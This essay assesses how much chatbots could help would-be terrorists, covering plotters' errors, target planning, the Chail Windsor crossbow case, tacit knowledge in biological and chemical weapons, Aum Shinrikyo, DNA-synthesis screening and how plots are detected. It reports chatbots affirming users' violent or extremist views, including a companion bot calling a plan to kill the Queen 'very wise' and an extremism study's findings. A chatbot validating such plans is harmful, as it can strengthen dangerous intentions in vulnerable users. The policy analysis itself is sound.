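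Errors have ruined complex plots even when the plotters had help. Richard Reid had trained in Afghanistan and had al-Qaeda's backing, but he failed to blow up a transatlantic flight in December 2001. The Madrid bombers killed nearly 200 people, but according to the 2008 fieldwork report, they were sloppy enough that investigators quickly identified and tracked them, which prevented further attacks. If training from experienced militants did not prevent such errors, we should not expect written advice to do so.

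### How a conversation differs from a manual

Unlike a manual, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term, translate, adjust to what the user already knows, and answer follow-up questions. It can also save the user from reading a lot of irrelevant material. The online trainers Stenersen mentions could in principle do much of this, but a plotter had to find one, wait for a reply, and trust that the trainer was competent and not an undercover officer.

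According to Klempner, nearly half of lone actors already consult manuals. Since many of them already have written instructions, any uplift has to come from conversation with the chatbot. Klempner thinks this would mainly be help with diagnosing failures. He compares the would-be attacker to a "vibe coder", someone who can't program but gets working software by describing it to an AI model.

A chatbot can probably help with some of the physical problems in building a weapon, but progress would be much slower than in programming. Code runs in seconds, the error message goes straight back to the model, and a failed attempt wastes almost nothing. Someone building a weapon has to notice what went wrong and describe it, perhaps without knowing which details matter. Each test uses up materials and may injure the plotter or attract attention. An experienced trainer in the same room would see mistakes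 that the novice would never think to mention.

Some of what Kenney calls metis may be easier to supply than his argument implies. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar had trouble with English and with renting a flat, everyday problems that a chatbot handles well, though it could not have made them competent pilots. Metis includes skill of hand or eye, which takes practice, and ordinary local knowledge, which an outsider used to pick up by living somewhere or asking a neighbour. Conversation with a chatbot can replace some of the ways people gained that local knowledge.

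The user also has to tell good advice from bad. At a symposium covered in Capital News Service's *Terrorists Find Wealth of Information on the Web* (2010), Kenney said many of the bomb-making recipes then online were incorrect. A chatbot might correct such mistakes, repeat them or add its own, and a novice may be unable to tell which, particularly when the answer is fluent and confident.

Suppose, for illustration, that a task requires ten correct answers, one mistake ruins it, and a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time. A novice who accepts every answer succeeds about 60 percent of the time. An expert needs the chatbot less, but one who catches and corrects four out of five of its mistakes succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

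This protection weakens as chatbots improve. At 99 percent accuracy, the novice would get through about 90 percent of the time and the expert about 98 percent. The novice's inability to recognise errors is a good reason to doubt that a mediocre chatbot could replace a teacher, but it doesn't rule out that a better one could. Even if every answer were correct, the novice would still lack practice.

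### Planning and choosing a target

Planning an attack seldom depends on secret information. Jordan found that jihadists mostly chose targets that the authorities cannot fully protect because the public needs easy access to them. Anyone can find out where such places are. A chatbot could help someone gather the information faster and organise it, which would help a group attacking together more than one person with a knife.

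However, Kenney counts surveying a target among the skills people learn by practice, because local conditions vary. Even a well-organized written plan may be wrong about the place.

Attacks on a particular person, the second most common type in Jordan's study, depend more on information because the attacker has to know where the victim will be. The best-documented British case involving a chatbot is of this type. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

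*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes how Chail looked for his target. In September, more than two months before he began using the chatbot, he searched the internet for information about Christmas at Sandringham, another royal residence. He searched the web again from Windsor two days before the attack. His journal mentions the chatbot telling him that his target would be at a castle, which was of little use for finding the Queen. The chatbot seems to have added almost nothing to his planning beyond what a search engine provided.

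British law already covers most planning help from chatbots. Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, explains in his annual review, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, that anyone who uses a chatbot intending to commit terrorism commits a preparation offence. Possessing information designed to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence even without that intention. Hall doubts, however, that the offence of receiving terrorist training would apply to someone who trains himself with a general-purpose chatbot, because no other person has provided the training.

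### Keeping going and giving up

Some plotters have the know-how, the weapon and the plan but do not go through with the attack. Al-Qaeda intended Saajid Badat to blow up an airliner, as Reid had tried to do. Badat backed out and broke with the organisation, though he kept the explosives at home until British police arrested him in December 2003. More technical advice would have made no difference to him, but encouragement at the right moment might have persuaded him to go ahead.

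A chatbot could affect resolve in two ways. Klempner emphasises the practical one, that fewer people drop out if a chatbot reduces the effort, even if it expresses no view about the attack. A chatbot could also endorse the plan when a plotter is having doubts. This would apply even to simple attacks, where a chatbot can add little know-how.

Chail's case is the main evidence for encouragement by chatbots, but it is more ambiguous than short accounts suggest. He told a psychiatrist that he came up with the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join the app where he created his artificial companion, Sarai, until 2 December, just over three weeks before the attack.

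During those weeks he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether she still loved him. When he said that his purpose was to kill the Queen, she replied that this was "very wise", according to The Journal, an Irish news site that reported the prosecution's account. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and she reassured him that it would be all right. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. (He had also confided in a horse.)

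Yet Sarai had also told him on 11 December that she wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. An arrested man has reasons to claim that he changed his mind, and Hilliard says he treated Chail's accounts with caution. He nevertheless accepted that remembering Sarai's words led Chail to abandon the plan.

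The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis but largely agreed about the chatbot's possible influence. One thought loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, did not think he was psychotic but agreed that its supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions. Chail said the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in hospital.

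The chatbot seems to have reinforced an existing plan and later, by chance, helped to end it. We can't tell whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, but he may well have, since he had already spent most of a year on the idea and had bought the weapon.

### Hall's warning and its critics

Hall is concerned with an earlier stage, when a chatbot might turn a lonely person into someone who wants to attack. In the stage model, this would increase *N*, the number of people who try. He calls chatbot radicalisation the most difficult legal problem that generative AI poses for terrorism law, partly because of what he calls a "closed loop", a private conversation between one person and a chatbot. Encouraging a chatbot to commit terrorism is not a terrorist offence, and no one else receives what the chatbot writes. The law applies only if the person begins preparing an attack or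 acquires instructional material.

Hall knows of no chatbot designed to radicalise terrorists, and he sees little evidence that new laws are needed to deal with an existing problem. He thinks there may still be some benefit in acting early, because the internet has revealed many susceptible loners, including children. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that he considered the threat theoretical without further evidence of use in practice.

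Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, examines the warning and finds little evidence for it. Hall had chatted with a persona modelled on an Islamic State commander, which tried to recruit him, but its creator had apparently made it as satire or provocation. Hall also draws an analogy with the popularity of sexual chatbots, but Allen objects that demand for artificial romance is weak evidence of demand for artificial extremists. A terrorist chatbot would also have to attract users, who would mostly need to seek it out, and survive attempts to take it down. Allen describes such chatbots as "more a spectre than a reality", but does not dismiss the danger, since the technology to build them exists.

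Allen writes that by December 2025 plotters in several countries had used chatbots for planning, but that Chail's was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise themselves towards political violence. Even that may overstate the chatbot's role, because Hilliard found that Chail had formed his plan months before he met Sarai. If so, his case shows that a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve but is poor evidence that one can create a terrorist.

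### What the conversation tests found

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London organisation that studies extremism, has tested how often chatbots go along with extremist users. In its study, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), two analysts posed as users of ten chatbots in 180 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. The conversations dealt with antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In some the simulated user was merely curious, in others he already held extreme views, and in others he wanted to act on them. The analysts scored about 1,800 responses from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

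One fringe system accounted for 162 of the 216 responses that scored 4 or higher. The nine mainstream systems produced the other 54, which was about one in 30 of their responses. The rate was about 6 percent for the three companion chatbots and 2 percent for the six general-purpose ones. A single companion produced 22 of the companions' 33 high-risk responses, which makes that difference less reliable. The researchers had also given the companions loyal, non-judgemental personalities, which may have made them more agreeable.

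The findings about users who wanted to act are the most relevant to resolve. Mainstream systems were no firmer with these users than with curious ones, with average risk scores of 1.7 and 1.8. About one in five responses to users who wanted to act affirmed their view without challenging it, and about one in 75 encouraged or escalated it. Excluding the fringe system, average risk also rose from 1.6 in the first exchange to 2.1 in the tenth. However, none of the systems encouraged violence, and even the fringe one argued against it.

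These results make it plausible that a chatbot would validate the grievance of someone who is wavering about an attack, but they don't show that validation makes such a person more likely to continue. The users were researchers, the conversations were short, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data connecting such conversations to action. Their description of the Windsor case also overstates the chatbot's role. They describe a prolonged relationship in which Chail's fantasy developed into a moral justification for killing the Queen, but the relationship lasted 23 days and, by his own account, he already had the justification.

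Chatbots also do not always agree with users. One general-purpose chatbot in the study consistently challenged the user, recognised where the conversation was heading and suggested talking to someone he trusted. Chatbots might therefore talk some people out of violence as well as encourage others. We would hear much less about the people they dissuaded, because plotters who quietly give up are rarely noticed. Chail's second thoughts, for example, are known only because he was already in the grounds of Windsor Castle when he had them.

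## Hands-on skill in biological and chemical weapons

No terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, although many of the relevant laboratory methods have been public for decades. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja (2015) says his usual explanation for this did not satisfy him. He came to find it more convincing that the weapons depend on tacit knowledge and on organisations that can build it up. If that is right, how much biology a chatbot knows is a poor guide to how much it could help an attacker.

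### From Polanyi to nuclear weapons

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist working in Britain in the mid-twentieth century, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Polanyi had a political purpose because he feared state planning of science. He thought scientists should run science themselves, since knowledge so personal could never belong to the state.

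Historians and sociologists later used the idea to study how skill moves from one laboratory to another. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring somebody from Berkeley.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made the argument about nuclear weapons, drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the world would have uninvented these weapons in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something close to reinventing them.

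Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This includes both knowledge that nobody has had a reason to write down and knowledge that nobody could write down. A chatbot might supply a good deal of the first kind but very little of the second, and much of the present disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge is of each kind.

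The nuclear cases show that written plans were not enough, but they don't isolate the effect of missing skill. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American bomb project, and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. However, they also had to build an entire nuclear industry. The Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952, is better evidence because it had trained staff and all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, but its designers had set out to build weapons completely unlike those from Los Alamos, so missing skill may not fully explain the failures.

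Both programmes succeeded in the end. Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. He also points out that the skill a task requires can fall over time. When the standard technique for copying DNA was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories now buy a machine. Evidence about how hard something was in 1952 or 1985 may therefore overstate how hard it is today.

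### Skill in state biological programmes

Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. Her paper *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* concludes that a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure, because part of the necessary skill lay in the experience the plant's workers had accumulated. In a 2013 talk that Patel wrote up, Vogel argued that American analysts concentrated on codified knowledge and forgot this tacit kind. She warned in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* that such blind spots could cause intelligence failures.

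Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has developed the argument furthest. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that past programmes could gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail. For her 2014 book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists at length. She argues that specialised knowledge matters more in this field because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably.

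Her clearest example, which she retells in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive written protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until a team from the institute came to work beside them. The process took five years, including three spent adapting the method to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings. The final weapon differed from the original. Staff at another plant had similar trouble with a smallpox weapon.

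The three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk are at least as important as the teaching for which the case is often cited. The visitors could pass on what they knew, but nobody, including them, knew how to make the method work at the new site, so the staff had to find out by experiment. A perfect written record of the designers' skill would not have made the experiments unnecessary, though good advice might have shortened them.

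Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no individual can hold all the tacit knowledge a programme needs. Some of it is personal, including habits that are essential to a result but that a scientist may not be aware of. Teams also have knowledge that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's work habits can help or hinder people in learning from each other. Covert programmes usually start with little expertise and then, to stay secret, restrict the contact through which people would gain more.

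It is unclear how far these findings apply to terrorists. States wanted weapons that met military requirements and that they could mass-produce, and a terrorist might settle for much less. But a terrorist would also lack a state's institutes, legal protection and ability to send for the original designers. We cannot tell from the state programmes alone which difference matters more.

### Aum Shinrikyo

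The best evidence about a terrorist group concerns Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is based on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project.

Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than most plotters. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

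Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made several attempts to use biological weapons, none of which is known to have harmed anyone. Its chemical programme was more effective. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of the think tank that published Danzig's study, says the cult's nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The toll was terrible, but limited for a group trying to bring on the end of the world.

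Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while appropriately trained chemists can follow a recipe. He also noted that the lead biologist had specialised in viruses, although the cult was working with bacteria. Later accounts sometimes omit this detail. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, lists microbiologists among the cult's specialists, but Bleek says that the programme's head was not a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of work with bacteria. If Bleek is right, the case is mainly evidence about a scientist working outside his field, and we should not cite it as proof that even the right experts fail.

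The cult's organisation also caused problems. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's main observations. Senior members did most of the key work themselves, which protected secrecy but limited the skills available. The strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund, but gave control to people who were not well placed to judge them. Even occasional police action was highly disruptive. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

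Others emphasise the atmosphere inside the cult. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is badly suited to sound scientific judgement. CNAS adds that leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara.

The failure has so many explanations that it is impossible to tell from this case how much was due to a lack of hands-on skill. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that if the cult had got past one obstacle, several others would probably have stopped it. The case still supports the claim that money, motivation and scientific degrees are not enough.

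We can only roughly guess what a chatbot would have changed. The leaders could have consulted one without letting another member into the secret, which would have eased the trade-off between secrecy and skill. A chatbot would have helped much less with subordinates who reported false progress or a leader who kept changing his mind.

A single failure is also weak evidence about other groups' chances. A well-funded group would fail two times in three if the true success rate for such groups were one in three, and nine times in ten if it were one in ten. Seeing one group fail therefore favours the lower rate by only 0.9 to 0.67, or about 1.35 to 1. Bleek knows of only one other comparable non-state effort, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media in 2001, so a larger sample is not available.

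Danzig and his colleagues did not find the cult's failures reassuring. The cult persisted through repeated accidents, and it failed significantly before it succeeded with chemical weapons. A CNAS press release (2011) quotes their comparison with Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

As chatbots improved, people used this history to argue that they posed little biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gave other reasons. It concluded that the models available to the public at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access, mostly because the information was already available and was only one part of what an attacker needs.

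In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that such assessments give a false sense of security. They want analysts to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They also say the usual tests miss ways AI could help both non-experts and people who already have skills.

The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. The post then breaks the supposed barrier down into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argues that a model can describe each of them.

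Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training or teacher and learnt from the internet. They devote a chapter to him and assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations needed to work with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

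The Breivik case is good evidence that a person can master difficult technical work without a teacher, but weaker evidence that tacit knowledge doesn't matter. According to the blog post, he stressed in his notes that following written instructions was not enough, and that he had to make choices to suit his circumstances and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. That sounds like acquiring tacit knowledge by practice. He is also only one success, and many others who plotted conventional attacks had instructions and failed. And if Danzig is right that working with bacteria requires a feel that chemistry does not, a bomb-maker's success is weaker evidence about biology than Brent and McKelvey suggest.

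The dialogues with the models are limited in a different way, because they show that a model could describe the steps correctly but not that an untrained person could carry them out. Those three models are also long out of date, so any weakness in their answers should not reassure anyone about current models.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that analysts who dismiss the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that an expert could state if asked. She accepts that some tacit knowledge can be stated this way, but says that an individual's unconscious habits and a team's shared knowledge cannot. She also criticizes assessments for concentrating on the first stage of development, because each later stage requires different skills and someone has to make the stages fit together.

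People have warned since the 1980s that one new technology after another would "de-skill" biological weapons, and part of her case is that each warning overlooked the same obstacles. This history is a reason to doubt the next such warning, but it doesn't prove that warning wrong. Some of these technologies, such as the DNA-copying machine, did remove the need for particular skills. A chatbot also differs from a tool that simplifies one step, because it can answer questions about any of them.

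### What conversation can replace

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Some expert knowledge is unwritten only because it never seemed worth publishing, and on that kind Brent and McKelvey have the stronger argument. A test described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) targets this knowledge with multiple-choice questions whose answers should be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has not tried the procedure. The models OpenAI tested scored above a strong individual expert's 63 percent but no higher than the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus. Since every answer in such a test is already in words, a high score shows that a model can supply what experienced people can put into words, but not whether a user would acquire their practical skill.

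AI may also be able to put into words some knowledge that experts have never been able to express. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study outside biology, reports that models can work out the tacit knowledge behind experts' decisions and express it as steps for novices. This weakens the assumption that knowledge cannot be passed on if experts cannot explain it. However, the method needs a record of expert behaviour, and it suits judgement better than manual skill.

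Whether a chatbot could help diagnose a failed attempt is harder to judge. It can ask questions as an experienced colleague would, but, as with bomb-making, it depends on what the beginner notices and reports. Olvera describes laboratory biology as an apprenticeship, in which a novice working alone may spoil a sample and take weeks to learn why, if they ever do.

Pictures and video may narrow this gap. Olvera notes that AI systems can already comment on laboratory work from live video. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that novices in its trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, and suggests that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text. YouTube is part of the baseline, though, so what novices learn from it is not uplift.

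Manual skill takes repetition, but advice can affect how much. Suppose a beginner needs 40 attempts to master a delicate task and can make two a week, for a total of 20 weeks. A chatbot that explained each failure well enough to halve the number of attempts would save ten weeks. The beginner would still have to make the remaining 20 attempts and would need a place and materials for them. This fits Dennis's view of tacit knowledge as a source of delay better than the idea that it either stops people or doesn't.

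A chatbot seems least able to help with teamwork. It could answer questions that a missing specialist would have answered, but it could not draw on what a group had learnt together at its own site unless somebody recorded it. It also could not easily get people who distrust each other to share bad news.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that chatbots may be materially lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge, but its participants did desk-based tasks, which don't test manual skill. A reader of Olvera's essay who reports having worked with DNA calls its account a slight exaggeration, saying that much routine laboratory work takes only ordinary coordination and first-year university training. The same reader attributes Aum's failure to "freakish incompetence". An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but laboratory tasks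 do vary greatly in difficulty.

In the long run, automation could matter more than conversation, because machines can do laboratory work that beginners can't. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. But the systems she describes belong to well-funded laboratories and need experts to adjust them for each new kind of work. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly argues that AI might not transform the risk but could gradually lower the barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. The obstacle for an attacker would then be getting access to the machines.

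### Novices and trained scientists

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. Novices have more to learn, but trained scientists can make better use of the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts can better interpret AI's advice, though they would still have to check it in the laboratory.

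A scientist from a neighbouring field, who has general laboratory skills but not the particular ones required, may have more to gain than a novice or a specialist in the task. The head of Aum's biological programme was roughly in this position.

How much a chatbot helps depends on who is using it. Suppose it closes some share of the gap between a person's current chance of acquiring the know-how and 100%, and that a novice can use little of its advice while a specialist can use, say, half.

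| Person | Chance of acquiring the know-how without a chatbot | Share of the gap closed | Chance with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Scientist from a neighbouring field | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Specialist | 90% | 50% | 95% |

The chatbot triples the novice's chance, an increase of two percentage points. It raises the chance of the scientist from a neighbouring field by 21 points but does not double it. Which group adds more to the danger depends on how many people in each want to attack. With 1,000 novices and ten scientists who want to attack, the chatbot would make about 20 more novices and two more scientists capable. If it closed 0.1 percent of the novices' gap instead of 2 percent, it would make about one more novice capable, and the scientists would add more to the danger.

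An experiment with 75 novices in each group could easily miss that difference, because we would expect about one success without the chatbot and two with it, too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Even if a much larger trial found no benefit for novices, that would not count against the scientist's 21 points, because scientific training reduces the difficulties with equipment and bad advice that novices face. Results from experts may not apply to novices either. If experts write better plans with a chatbot than without one, part of the improvement may come from catching errors and knowing what to ask, and a novice would have neither advantage.

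## How materials controls, informants and tips stop plots

Someone who knows exactly how to build a weapon still has to get the materials without anyone calling the police. In the stage model, *m* is the chance of getting the materials and *u* is the chance of remaining undiscovered. Both depend largely on other people, such as sellers, relatives, informants and police officers, most of whom never see a plotter's conversation with a chatbot.

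### Licences and reports of suspicious purchases

Governments restrict who may buy the most dangerous materials and ask sellers to report suspicious purchases of other materials. Under a licensing system, buyers have to prove who they are and why they need the product, and the authorities can check their background first. With reporting, the product stays on sale, but the authorities rely on the seller to notice when a purchase doesn't make sense.

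The EU both restricts and monitors sales of chemicals that people can make into explosives. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying chemicals on one list above set concentrations, although member states may license individuals to buy some of them. Businesses that want these chemicals must show the seller who they are and what they will use them for. Chemicals on a second list remain on open sale. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either list within 24 hours, and they must also report significant losses and thefts. Online marketplaces have reporting duties too.

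It is hard to tell how well these controls work, because nobody can count the would-be bombers who gave up after a shop turned them away. According to the regulation's preamble, the 2013 law it replaced helped reduce the threat, but stronger controls were needed. Jihadists in Europe now mostly attack with knives, though the controls are only one possible reason.

American evidence suggests that purchases seldom start an investigation. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, 68 of which it classed as foiled. The first clue in those 68 was never a report of someone acquiring or stockpiling materials. But weapons and bomb components were among the things police found most often when they were searching for some other reason.

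Strom and colleagues leave this question open. Perhaps fewer sellers knew what to report in those years. People who could not buy something may also have asked an acquaintance for it, and the acquaintance's tip would then have been the first clue.

In February 2011 the FBI arrested Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, after a chemical supplier and a freight company each reported his order as suspicious. He had studied chemical engineering and already had bomb-making instructions. A chatbot might have improved those instructions, but it would not have gotten him the chemicals he ordered.

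Norwegian customs had given the security service a list of people who had bought from a foreign chemical supplier. Anders Breivik's name was on it, but the service had not followed up by the time he attacked in July 2011.

A chatbot can explain what a material does, but it cannot supply the material or issue a licence for it. Know-how still helps somewhat at this stage, because a competent person wastes less material on failed attempts. Materials controls and tips from sellers also do less to stop simple attacks, since a seller is unlikely to report someone for buying a kitchen knife.

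### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is screening gene-synthesis orders. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that build it from a digital sequence. Before filling an order, companies that screen use software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a trained employee checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Companies also check customers' identities and institutions, and they can refuse an order and, in serious cases, report it.

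In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and several screening companies reported in *Science* that existing screening software had missed some potentially dangerous sequences. The developers issued updates that closed most of the gap. The test measured only the software, so it provides little evidence of how well employees judge flagged orders.

Rules on screening were still unsettled as 2026 began. The United States has had voluntary guidance since 2010. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain also relies on voluntary guidance, published in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the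 European Parliament and national governments.

Screening therefore depends heavily on companies' own decisions, and many of the largest have agreed to a common standard through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Screening is useful against chatbot users because it doesn't depend on what the customer knows. A novice with excellent advice and an expert with none would place the same order, and the company would ask both why they wanted it. A customer who passed this check would still have all the laboratory work to do.

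### How the authorities first hear of a plot

Strom and colleagues examined how the 68 foiled plots first came to official attention. The first clue came from federal law enforcement in 20 cases, state or local police in 15, members of the public in 20, and intelligence work in 13. Law enforcement and the public together supplied about 80 percent of these clues.

| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
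| Someone reported or revealed a specific plot | 29 |
| Links to known terrorists or to earlier terrorist acts | 17 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Suspicious activity | 10 |

The authorities discovered the 29 plots in the first row because of something a plotter told or asked someone. In 12 of them, a member of the public tipped off the authorities, and in another 12 a plotter unknowingly sought help from an undercover agent or informant. Plotters gave themselves away online in three cases and threatened their target directly in two.

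Luck also played a part. In six of the 12 cases that began with another crime, the police were dealing with something unrelated, such as a traffic stop or a parole violation. Only one plot came to light through a report of someone apparently scouting a target, although official guidance had heavily emphasised that behaviour.

The first clue justified a full investigation by itself in 31 cases, while in 34 the authorities had to search, question or watch people before opening one. Matching names across separate investigations, or "connecting the dots", was decisive in only three cases.

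Some attacks went ahead after the authorities failed to follow up clues fully. Strom and colleagues found earlier warnings in seven of the 18 plots that attackers carried out, and in four of these the authorities had not fully pursued the warnings. Almost a year before the 1999 Columbine school shooting, for example, police drafted an application to search the home of one of the attackers, who had been boasting online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search.

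These counts come from public sources, and Strom and colleagues warn against treating them as statistics. Intelligence agencies keep some of their successes secret, so the counts probably understate their share. All the cases predate chatbots, and most predate the smartphone, so I expect the share of clues that come from online activity to be higher now than three in 68.

### Leakage by lone attackers

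Terrorism researchers call it leakage when a plotter reveals violent intentions to other people before an attack. Leakage is common even among people who act alone, many of whom are socially isolated. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014). In about 64 percent of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism.

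Even so, lone plotters are harder to stop. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the 35 plots by individuals were carried out, compared with 16 percent of plots by groups. A plotter's disclosure helps only if the listener takes it seriously and tells someone in authority, who then acts. The father of the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 had told American officials about his son's extremist views and disappearance. They opened a file on the son but did not add him to the main terrorist screening database.

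Leakage is also much easier to recognise in hindsight. The study by Gill and colleagues looked back at what known terrorists had said, so its data could not show how many other people said similar things and did nothing. Someone who hears a friend talk about violence has to judge whether he means it, often with no training and a good deal to lose by being wrong. Companies that read alarming chatbot conversations face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

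### Informants, stings and the dispute over entrapment

Gruenewald and colleagues write that the main way of thwarting jihadist plots in the United States was for the FBI to introduce suspects to informants or undercover agents. In these sting operations, agents offered help with planning and preparing an attack. Civil rights groups have questioned whether the police largely manufactured some of the plots.

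*Illusion of Justice*, a 2014 report by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, found that nearly half of more than 500 federal terrorism convictions came from cases involving informants. In almost 30 percent, an informant had played an active part in the plot. Critics say many of these people were poor, mentally ill or easily led, and would never have attacked anyone on their own. The FBI's defenders reply that someone who presses what he thinks is a detonator has shown what he is willing to do, and that waiting to see whether he finds a real bomb would put the public at risk.

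Under American law, entrapment is a defence if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. Juries in terrorism cases have rarely accepted this defence. One exception may be the case over the 2020 plot to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, in which informants took part. The defendants argued entrapment. The first jury acquitted two men and could not agree on two others, whom a second jury convicted.

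The Newburgh Four, from a poor town in New York State, were convicted of plotting to attack synagogues and military aircraft. An informant had offered one of them $250,000, and the FBI had provided fake weapons. An appeals court upheld the convictions, but in 2023 the judge who had sentenced the men to 25 years ordered the early release of three of them, writing that the FBI had invented the conspiracy.

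The disagreement about stings is similar to the one about chatbots. An informant can provide know-how, encouragement and what appear to be real materials, so the question is how far the suspect would have got without that help. As with chatbot uplift, nobody observed what would have happened otherwise.

The entrapment defence covers pressure from the state, so a defendant could not use it on the ground that a company's chatbot had encouraged them.

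### Fewer people to ask

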